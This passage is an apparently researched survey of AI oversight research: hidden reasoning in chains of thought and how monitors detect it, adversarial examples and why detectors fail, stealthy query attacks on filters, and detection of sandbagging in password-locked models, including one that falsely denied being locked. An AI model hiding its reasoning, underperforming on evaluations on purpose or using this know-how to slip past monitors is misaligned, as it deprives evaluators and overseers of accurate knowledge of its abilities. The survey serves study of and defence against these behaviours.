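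Hiding a given series of numbers was much easier. Claude Opus 4.5 hid eight single digits perfectly, and the monitor noticed only about one in a hundred of its texts with single digits. The model got 92% of the numbers right in the shortest series, with four digits in total, but its accuracy fell to 19% for series with 26 digits in total, so even sending hidden messages became unreliable as they grew longer.

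Karpov used only prompts, and the reasoning test covered only one type of code. His results therefore support those of Schulz and colleagues on prompted models, but don't show what training could achieve.

### Rewording a model's reasoning

These experiments test whether models can hide reasoning when asked to. In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether its Claude Mythos Preview model had started doing so without being asked.

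Anthropic took 9,000 chains of thought in which the model had solved mathematics problems and had another model paraphrase them. Paraphrasing should remove most of any information hidden in the wording. Anthropic then trained one copy of the *base model* (the model before it had learned to reason at length) on the original texts and another copy on the paraphrases. The two copies scored very similarly on mathematics. Anthropic concluded that humans can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning.

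The originals came from an earlier version of the model that had been through most of its reinforcement learning. Anthropic expects the final version would give similar results.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of test can miss hidden reasoning. Some codes survive paraphrasing, and the base model might not learn to use a code from a limited number of examples. The test can also raise a false alarm if the paraphrase loses a legitimate step. A model also has little reason to disguise ordinary mathematics. The result is good evidence that the model doesn't habitually hide its reasoning in a code, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it had something to hide.

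Training may also have rewarded the model for making its chain of thought look good. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the program that calculated the reward. Anthropic doesn't know whether this significantly affected the model's reasoning.

### Comparing two readers

Statistical tests compare a suspicious text with innocent ones. For a model's reasoning, this is circular because someone would first have to know which texts were innocent. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure what a text lets readers do.

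They give the text to two models. The *receiver* may know the code. The *sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Each model attempts some task with the text and without it, and the improvement measures how useful the text is to that model. The *steganographic gap* is

usefulness to the receiver − usefulness to the sentinel.

Dividing the gap by the usefulness to the receiver gives the share of the useful information that the sentinel can't use.

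In one experiment, researchers trained a model to keep track of a coin using code words for heads and tails. The model's text raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and the accuracy of a sentinel trained on half of the code words by 37 points. The 15-point gap was 29% of the useful information. The gap was 92% for a sentinel that had learned none of the code words and about zero for a sentinel identical to the model.

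This method compares how much a text helps a model that understands its hidden message with how much it helps one that doesn't. It can detect even perfectly secure messages, which can't be found by inspecting the text. For example, if a message contains hints for passing a difficult software test, the model that understands them will pass more often. The method should also cause fewer false alarms about odd but harmless wording, because wording that helps both models equally produces no gap in their performance.

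The result depends on the task, however. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers readable. The sentinel could still use the text to solve the problems, so there was almost no gap. The gap was large when the task was to notice remarks showing the reasoning model's awareness of being tested. An auditor who chose only the mathematical task would have missed that larger gap.

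A text can be harmful even when the gap is zero. In another experiment, a model learned to summarize loan applications negatively for English applicants and positively for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. The trained model and an untrained sentinel both predicted the loan decisions from these summaries with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. Any capable reader could see the bias, but a monitor that searched only for mentions of nationality would have missed it.

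The method can also help repair a text. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to shrink the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It almost eliminated the gap, mainly by making the text more useful to the sentinel. Letting a sentinel reason for longer also reduced the gap, because it deciphered the code more often.

An auditor must be able to show the same text to both models, test their responses safely, and see the effect during the test. A hidden instruction that matters only months later would go undetected. Choosing a sentinel may be harder still. A copy of the suspect model might understand the code, while a weaker model might fail to follow difficult but honest reasoning and create a false gap. In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the hidden content themselves, so nobody knows how often the method would raise false alarms about ordinary reasoning.

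### Reasoning that leaves no text

None of these tests can find reasoning that a model never writes down. If a harmful task takes only a few steps, the model can work them out internally and only has to avoid mentioning them.

Anthropic therefore claims only that if a topic doesn't appear in Mythos Preview's chain of thought, the model is probably not reasoning about it in a long series of dependent steps. The chain of thought may still leave out important information. Anthropic found that its recent models gain a little from meaningless filler text, much like the full stops in NEST. This extra computation has to happen almost entirely in parallel, so it can't replace a long sequential calculation. But Anthropic concedes that some harmful behaviour, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may not need one.

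The skills needed for hidden reasoning seem to be improving. Karpov found that average accuracy at hiding given numbers rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend is less clear for OpenAI's models. The GPT-5 series scored below GPT-4.1, partly because it refused more often.

In June 2026, Anthropic described the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Such text is harder to monitor, but it isn't evidence of steganographic reasoning, which is disguised as something else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and at completing secret side tasks. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

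Schulz and colleagues give three possible reasons why nobody has seen steganographic reasoning in commercial models: training rarely rewards it, models control their chains of thought poorly, and the skill is hard to learn. Mythos 5.1 suggests that poor control may not last. The researchers could afford to train only smaller models, so it remains uncertain how hard the skill is for the strongest ones. They would like the leading AI companies to run the same training experiments on their own models.

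## Adversarial examples and the detectors built to catch them

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to cause a program to make a mistake. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that an image classifier labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the photograph, the classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. This adversary changes only the input and not the model, unlike someone who poisons training data.

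Researchers usually require the altered picture to stay within some distance ε of a natural one. The most common measure of distance is the largest change to any single colour value. Digital pictures store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of ε = 8/255 lets the adversary change every value by up to 8. Another common measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

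A classifier's *robust accuracy* at ε is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly whatever the adversary does within that limit. Researchers normally estimate it by running the strongest attacks they have. A better attack can only lower the estimate, so published values tend to be too high.

### A limit that many attackers can ignore

The distance rule looks like a stealth constraint, but it is mostly a research convention. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found it in well over fifty papers on defences and asked which real attackers would have to obey it. They sorted attackers by what the input has to preserve:

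| What the input has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | They found no convincing case |
| Keep the content of a given original | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Look like a genuine input | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Carry a certain content or function | Spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone |

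People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally have to get past a program that scans for copyrighted video, but their viewers will accept a cropped picture. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so has no original to stay close to. Papers on defences often mention an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no expertise and always works.

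Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, yet it changes many colour values by a large amount. Two pictures can be the same distance from an original even though one looks nearly perfect and the other is obviously damaged.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend the rule in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, calling robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. A classifier that fails at 8/255 will also fail against an adversary with more freedom, though one that succeeds at 8/255 may still fail to stop a spammer. The rule also lets researchers compare defences by a single number.

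### Ten detectors

Because robust classifiers proved so hard to build, many researchers tried to detect adversarial examples instead. With a detector in place, the adversary needs a picture that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts as natural. If some property distinguished adversarial examples from natural pictures, meeting both conditions might require a much larger change to the picture, or might be impossible. Researchers can measure the extra change needed to evade the detector.

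Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Six of the detectors did much worse than expected even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. One that caught 99% of simple attacks caught only 81% of a stronger kind, with a false-positive rate of 28%.

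When the adversary did take the detector into account, all ten failed. The table gives the average increase in distance from the original picture that some of them forced:

| How the detector works | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A network learns to recognise adversarial examples | about 10% | under 5% |
| A network inspects the classifier's internal values | not reported | 34% |
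| A test measures how typical those internal values are | 86% | detector did not work |
| The classifier runs many times with random variations, to see whether its answer changes | 80% | about fivefold |

The last detector made the adversary's task noticeably harder, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one they hadn't completely broken. But the original changes to the photographs were so small that changes five times as large were still invisible. On the digits, the largest changes were just becoming visible.

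The most instructive failure was a detector that relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset rather than a general property of adversarial examples. It looked for pixel patterns that were prominent in adversarial digits but nearly absent from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the blank border around every MNIST digit, where natural pixels are almost always exactly zero and typical attacks left faint marks. The difference disappeared on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

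Other signs were no more reliable. The test of typicality was useless on photographs because it rated the altered photograph as more typical than the original in 80% of cases. A general statistical test for differences between two sets of pictures found none between natural and adversarial photographs, even with 10,000 of them. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property intrinsically separates adversarial examples from natural pictures. They did not prove that none exists, and both of their datasets were simple.

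### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt such detectors. It treats a detector as a classifier that may also refuse to answer. The detector is robust on a genuine picture at distance ε if it labels that picture correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or refuses to answer. This seems much easier than always giving the right label.

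His theorem shows that it is only a little easier. From a detector robust at distance ε, one can construct a classifier robust at ε/2 on the same pictures. The construction needs no additional training data but takes an enormous amount of computing.

Suppose one team announces a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and another announces a detector with 90% at 8/255. In 2022, specialists would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The second claim is harder to judge because detectors have no comparable record, but by the theorem it implies the first, so it deserves just as much doubt.

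To see why, let *x* be a genuine picture of a cat, and let *x*′ be a version that the adversary has moved by at most ε/2. The constructed classifier receives *x*′ and does the following:

1. Run the detector on *x*′. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search the pictures within ε/2 of *x*′ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that picture.

The small ball of radius ε/2 around *x*′ lies entirely inside the large ball of radius ε around *x*, because *x*′ is at most ε/2 from *x*. The detector never gives a wrong label in the large ball, so any picture the search finds in the small ball must have the label "cat". The search always finds a picture, because *x* itself lies in the small ball and the detector accepts it.

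The same relationship holds in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", and noise may flip some digits. If one or two digits flip, the receiver can tell that something went wrong, because turning one codeword into the other takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one flip. If 000 becomes 001, it is still closer to 000 than to 111, so the receiver correctly reads it as "no". If two digits flip and 000 becomes 011, it is closer to 111, and the receiver reads it as "yes". A code can therefore detect about twice as many errors as it can correct. In Tramèr's theorem, genuine pictures correspond to codewords and altered pictures to garbled ones.

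The theorem also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector accepts a picture only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it. Suppose the adversary moves the cat picture *x* by ε and the detector accepts the result, *x*′, as a dog. Then the classifier must label everything within ε/2 of *x*′ as "dog". But the picture halfway between *x* and *x*′ is also within ε/2 of *x*, so a robust classifier must label it "cat". This is a contradiction, so the detector can't accept *x*′ as a dog.

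Another drawback of this second construction, besides the computing, is that the detector rejects every unaltered picture that lies too close to one the classifier labels differently. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is therefore only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy, which can mean many false alarms.

### Claims that were too good

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For each, he compared the robustness claimed at ε with that of the best known classifiers at ε/2. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier more robust than any known. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the claimed robustness was 75%, while the best classifier at half the distance reached 30%. For the two exceptions, both from 2019, the claimed figures were 66% and 30%, below the 79% and 55% that the best classifiers reached.

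Some of the twelve are less implausible than others. One claimed 43% against 36% for the best classifier, and another 7% against 5%, so modest progress in classification would have matched them. At the other extreme, one paper's claim for handwritten digits covered changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. Within that limit, an adversary could often turn a 3 into a genuine 8, which no detector could rightly flag.

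Tramèr thinks the main cause was weak testing. Most of the papers showed that a detector caught some fixed attacks, then concluded that it would catch all of them. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors. The theorem alone doesn't prove any of the claims false, since a detector could in principle have been a breakthrough in classification too, but none of the papers mentioned one.

*Certified* defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the limit can succeed, provide a useful check. The best certified detector that Tramèr considered reached 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 32% and 33%. The theorem is less informative about certified defences, because unlimited computing could plausibly improve them. Still, the close match suggests that in practice, too, detectors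 withstand attacks at about twice the distance that classifiers do.

### What the theorem leaves open

The search in step 2 would take far too long to run. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and within a distance of 4/255 each can take up to nine values, so the number of pictures to search can have more than 2,900 digits. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if nobody can build an equally robust classifier that is fast enough to use.

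Tramèr doubts that this loophole matters much. The evidence he cites suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images, yet they do far worse on new ones. Nobody knew how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust, so a detector that implied a way to do so would be surprising. This is a good reason to be sceptical of new detectors, but it depends on the methods known in 2022 and isn't part of the proof.

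The theorem also requires a distance measure under which a direct route is never longer than a detour. Some attacks don't fit any such measure, so the proof doesn't cover them. One example is an adversary who can place a conspicuous sticker anywhere in a scene, a change that researchers usually measure by the sticker's size. Another is a spammer who starts from a blank page, because there is no genuine original to measure the distance from.

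### Robust classification in 2026

If robust classifiers had become much better, the theorem would also have made robust detectors more believable. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 models in four categories of RobustBench, the standard public ranking of robust classifiers, with ordinary classifiers. ImageNet, in the last row, is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories:

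| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model on untouched pictures | Best ordinary model on untouched pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Even the best defended model for CIFAR-10 misclassifies a quarter of the pictures when an adversary can make nearly invisible changes. It misclassifies 6.4% of untouched pictures, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design rather than the defence. Bunzel found that the gap was smaller between models of the same or similar design, but it rarely disappeared.

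If someone could run Tramèr's second construction on this CIFAR-10 model, the resulting detector would be robust at 16/255 on about 75% of pictures. It would also reject at least 18% of the genuine pictures that the model currently gets right, a false-alarm rate few operators would accept. Some of the old detector claims also still look too good. One paper claimed 81% robust accuracy at 20/255, which implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255, but the best model on the ranking doesn't reach 81% even at 8/255, which is easier.

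The newest model on the ranking dates from 2024, so the table may miss some recent progress. But Carlini also describes a plateau in his talk, after more than nine thousand papers. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a small network with a fast training method, which is good for fast training but far below the record.

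More training compute would probably help, but perhaps not enough. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated from hundreds of training runs that reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take an impractical amount of compute with existing methods. It also argued that progress so far is better than test scores suggest, because some altered test images no longer clearly match their labels, and classifiers should not be penalized for getting those wrong.

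These figures all assume that the adversary obeys one particular distance rule. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy fell below random guessing when the adversary could choose the most damaging attack for each model.

### Watching many queries

The theorem concerns a detector that judges one picture at a time, but a monitor often sees much more. An adversary without a copy of the model usually has to learn about it by submitting pictures and seeing which ones get through. Each submission is a *query*. On a social network that filters indecent images, for example, each query the filter flags could get the account suspended.

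Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, noticed that earlier research had counted only the total number of queries. They proposed a cost that treats flagged queries separately:

cost = all queries × cost of any query + flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged.

By this measure, existing attacks were far from stealthy, because the filter would have flagged at least half of their queries. Debenedetti and colleagues then designed versions that make fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones. In the most favourable case, the stealthier version cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries overall. For a different measure of distance, their stealthiest attack cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, while making 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They estimate that this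 second trade-off is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about a thousand times as bad for the adversary as an unflagged one.

Against a commercial image filter, the stealthier attack typically needed 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original. A site that suspends accounts after ten flagged uploads would still stop both attacks, at least until the adversary opened another account. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) similarly argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. Unflagged queries also burden the adversary. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), some stealthy attacks make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones.

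The extra queries also give the monitor a new kind of evidence. A long series of nearly identical pictures from one account is suspicious even if the filter accepts every one, because weak evidence adds up, as it did with the shifted sensor readings. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes several monitors that compare successive queries, and two of their weaknesses. Innocent users sometimes also send similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera, and a monitor that looks at each account separately can miss an adversary with several accounts.

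A monitor can compare queries across accounts instead. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested this on cyberattacks that an adversary had split among many conversations with an AI model. When innocent conversations outnumbered attack conversations by ten to one, a monitor that looked for connections between conversations caught 81% to 87% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 2.4% to 3.1%. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 75%, with a false-positive rate of 2.7%. The advantage was smaller with a hundred times as much innocent traffic, and a large AI company probably handles far more than that for each attack.

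### Why language has no natural ε

Researchers have since turned much of their attention from image classifiers to language models. An adversary might want a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, and a monitor might screen the prompts. We can't properly measure how robust such a monitor is at distance ε, because nobody has a good definition of ε for text. Adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning with very little change to its wording, and a complete rewrite may preserve the meaning exactly.

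There is usually no original input to measure from either. Rando and colleagues report that researchers almost always let the adversary write any prompt, since any input could in principle lead to a harmful answer. They add that even a successful attack is hard to define. If someone asks the model to repeat a harmful text they typed, it may produce harmful output without revealing any new weakness. People can also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, whereas a picture of a cat has one correct label.

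Tramèr's theorem requires a distance between inputs and a correct label for each one, so researchers can't use it to expose exaggerated claims about language-model monitors as they did with image detectors. Its equivalence between detection and robust classification may not hold for language models either. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detecting an adversarial input with making it harmless. They find that the two are equivalent for classification but not for some tasks in which a model generates its output.

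Carlini said text might be easier to defend than images, because a prompt offers far fewer possible variations than a picture. He worried more that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence worked. He said he could establish this within two days for an image classifier, but didn't think anyone knew how to do it for a language model. Rando and colleagues note that the original evaluations of some language-model defences overestimated their robustness. In 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence defeated most of the published defences they tested.

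## Sandbagging: hiding ability on tests

Developers and government institutes test new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. If a model scores low, its developer may release it with fewer safeguards, even if the model was sandbagging (scoring low on purpose). In that case, the adversary is the model, or a developer who trained it to fail, and the monitor is whoever judges the results.

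A sandbagger can stay hidden while giving up very little. Unlike the clerk, who had to hand in abnormal claims to gain anything, it only needs a low score, and honest weaker models get low scores all the time. If a strong model answered every question with the same probabilities as some weaker model, the statistical distance between the two would be zero, and no test of their answers could tell them apart. Evaluators also can't compare the score with the model's honest score, which is what they are trying to find out.

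### What a sandbagger has to keep consistent

A sandbagger that can't copy a weaker model perfectly has to invent its own mistakes and keep them consistent. Weaker models mostly fail the harder questions, so the sandbagger has to judge which questions a weaker model would find hard. Its scores on related skills have to match, since a model that writes excellent software but can't find a simple bug would look odd. It should also make the same mistake when someone rewords the question.

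Later use can also expose sandbagging. If a model fails a test and then solves harder problems of the same kind for its users, anyone who kept the test results can see the mismatch. A sandbagging model therefore has to limit the use of its hidden ability to settings where nobody makes that comparison, or to a time when detection no longer matters.

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, measured how closely a deliberately lowered score resembles real weakness. They trained a small Qwen model on the answers of an even smaller one, with an adjustable setting for how far its score should fall. On multiple-choice questions, it came within 1.9 percentage points of the requested score on average. The table compares the two models at almost the same overall score:

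| Questions | Original model | Deliberately weakened model | Honest weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 78% | 83% |
| Medium | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| Hard | 62% | 41% | 15% |
| All | 89% | 75% | 73% |

(The last row includes questions that every model or no model solved, which have no difficulty rating.)

The weakened model failed too many easy questions and solved far too many hard ones. It also chose answer D 46% of the time, whereas the honest weaker model chose no letter more than 28% of the time. At the lowest scores, D accounted for up to 97% of its new errors. Two Llama models weakened in the same way favoured A.

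People who read the answers one at a time would have missed this, because the evidence was in the totals, as it was with protracted theft. Two annotators labelled the type of mistake in 740 answers without knowing which model had written them. On the multiple-choice questions, the mix of mistakes was practically the same for the weakened model and the honest weaker one.

Gan and colleagues also found that an adversary who knows about the letter count can hide most of the pattern, but doing so makes the weakening less effective. In one test, weakening had cut the model's accuracy from 89% to 53%. Once the preference for D was gone, accuracy rose to 73%, so avoiding this simple check undid more than half of the reduction.

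The drawback was much smaller on tasks that required the model to call a program with the right settings. These tasks have no answer letter to favour, and the weakened model's errors closely resembled those of the weaker model. But this result comes from one family of models, and an attempt to repeat it with Llama was inconclusive.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when someone may be faking memory loss. They use tests in which the person has to choose between given answers. Someone who remembers nothing will guess and get a predictable share right, so a person who scores far below that share probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

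Random guessing on 100 four-option questions gets 25 right on average, and 15 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. A model that gets only 5 right has almost certainly used its knowledge to avoid correct answers.

Guessers don't have to choose each letter equally often, however. If a model always answers D, its score is the share of questions whose correct answer is D. Gan and colleagues therefore compare a model's score with the share of questions that have the rarest correct letter, which was 23.7% in their test. Any strategy that ignores the questions will score at least that much on average.

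They asked two leading models to answer 250 questions at a given percentage of their normal ability:

| Requested share of normal ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested |

Neither model could hit a requested score. Both did almost as well as usual until the requested score was low enough, and then failed nearly every question. Claude's 22.4% is too close to the 23.7% expected from guessing to show that it failed deliberately. A score of 1.2% suggests deliberate failure, because it means 3 correct answers where a guesser would expect at least 59.

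A sandbagger can easily avoid a test for below-chance scores by getting a quarter of the answers right. A model that could score 97% can still hide about 70 points this way. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who fake their symptoms, so the test misses most dishonest subjects, though it rarely flags an honest one.

Cacioli tried the test on three small models, using ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. He told the models that they were being evaluated and should deliberately underperform. Guessing would give 10%, and the lowest score among the twelve combinations of model and subject was 15.6%.

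Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction to do badly. Llama-3-8B followed it by favouring the middle of the list, choosing E 32% of the time and F 26%, rather than by avoiding the right answers. The instruction raised its accuracy by 33 points on physics questions whose correct answer was E.

Qwen and Phi were able to score below chance, but a general request to underperform didn't make them do it. When Cacioli asked specifically for the answer least likely to be correct, they scored below 10% in seven of eight cases, and as low as 2.4%.

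The preference for E might have come from how the questions were written. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), tested this by moving the answers to each question to different letters. Llama chose E for 51% of the questions before the change and 50% after it. In the reordered test, it got 72% of the questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A.

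The planned test on individual questions gave a less clear result. Llama kept the same letter for only 37% of the questions, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance for confirmation. The strength of the preference also varied between the two studies, although they used the same questions. Counting answer letters still takes little effort and would catch crude sandbagging. But only one of the three models showed the effect, and Cacioli doesn't know how often other unusual prompts would cause a false alarm.

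### The auditing game

The models in these studies were poor at pretending. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI to find out whether auditors could catch models that were better at it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reports the results.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to find out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team chose the tests, which covered general reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking challenges and noughts and crosses.

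The sandbaggers were *password-locked*, meaning they underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret password. With the password, each had to score at least 10 points higher on at least one test, which showed that the ability was hidden and not missing. Honest models could score no more than 5 points below the models the red team had made them from. The red team could give any model strange but harmless habits.

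The blue team received the models, their test results and a weaker model known to be honest. It wasn't allowed to compare the five models with each other, because a real auditor would often have only one. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 with training allowed. To win, it had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50%, and to support its accusations with clear evidence.

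| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests, imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the weaker model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

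The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training and two with it. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers on average. Before it could use training, the blue team reported that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The high probabilities it gave probably exaggerate its confidence, since the rules required a probability of at least 90% for a win.

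### Why reading the answers failed

The red team made Cedar by training Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. One question listed a clarinet, a couch, a flute, four chairs, five trombones and several other objects, and asked how many were musical instruments. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar counted the five trombones as one instrument and answered 8. The smaller model made a similar mistake and answered 6. Cedar hadn't been trained on this test, but its mistakes looked like those of an honest weak model.

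The blue team read transcripts by hand and with AI tools, and found nothing suspicious about Cedar but plenty that seemed suspicious about the honest models. One AI tool flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science test as possibly deliberate because it was so close to 50%. Yew behaved just like the weaker model that the blue team already trusted, but its padding made it look larger, so the team expected it to perform better.

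The blue team also tried to raise the models' scores with various prompts, including Bible verses. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts. The blue team never found a reliable way to distinguish a suspicious improvement from an ordinary one.

Asking the models directly doesn't work well either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models, including those from the game, eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three and Llama-3.1-8B on six, while Cedar falsely denied being password-locked.

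Less careful sandbaggers are easier to catch. In a 40-hour practice game, the red team used simpler models and gave the honest ones no distracting habits. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no honest model. The sandbagger it caught was trained on examples from a model told to underperform, and sometimes made obviously intentional errors.

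### Probes of internal activity

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The blue team trained probes to distinguish a model told to play an honest character from one told to play a dishonest character. If sandbagging involves activity similar to that of a model playing the dishonest character, the probes should react to it.

The probes reacted strongly to Cedar on many tests, which made them the best method the blue team had before it could use training. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and to its habit of repeating the answer options. The blue team could see what was setting off the probes but couldn't correct for it. The probes failed altogether on Oak, which had the same habits. The auditors therefore gave little weight to the probes' results, even where the probes were right about Cedar.

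Later studies suggest this caution was reasonable. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* reports that probes detected 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed different models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagging answers came from the same model, because the probes had learned to tell the models apart.

Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, found a similar problem. A probe that perfectly separated a sandbagging model from the original also flagged 99% of the answers from models with harmless extra training. The probe was detecting the extra training, which almost any model in use has had. Comparing the sandbagger with a harmless model trained in a similar way solved the problem for one pair of models, but mostly failed when the researchers repeated the training.

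### Why removal is easier than detection

The game's most useful result came from its second phase. The blue team took a question that was difficult for a model and trained the model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. The team then reran the whole test.

One correct demonstration from a test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers on that test. Cedar always ended up scoring higher than it did with the password, which is how the blue team caught it. Oak would have improved by 35 points on the hacking challenges, but the blue team ran out of time to try a demonstration on it, and the researchers found this out only afterwards.

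Some honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the trusted weaker model gained 10 on part of the reasoning test. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves. Oak's 35-point improvement was also misleading. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so the rest must have come from something other than unlocking.

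An improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. It might have learned something from the demonstration, such as the right format, or it might have needed a better prompt. An evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do can use the higher score whatever the explanation, but one who wants to know whether the model was hiding ability has to work out which explanation is right. Removing sandbagging therefore requires only that no model still underperforms, whereas detecting it also requires few false alarms.

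Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from each test, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the game, explains that the institute still wants to detect sandbagging because a model that hides its abilities might also deceive people in other ways. Outside testers also can't always train the models they examine.

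The demonstration has to come from a task on which the model is sandbagging. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points in noughts and crosses, since it was sandbagging on all three. But training Oak on other tests did not raise its score on the hacking challenges. A developer who doesn't know where a model is sandbagging would need a demonstration for every test.

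Training a sandbagging model on correct solutions may restore its performance only if the examples include the cue that triggers the sandbagging. Soopal and colleagues built models that failed mathematics problems only when a marker in the prompt announced an audit. Training one of them on 50 correct solutions without the marker didn't improve its score on prompts with the marker, which went from 4% to 1%. In an earlier trial on a different model, training on examples with the marker recovered 20 points, but this is weak evidence because the trial used only 25 questions.

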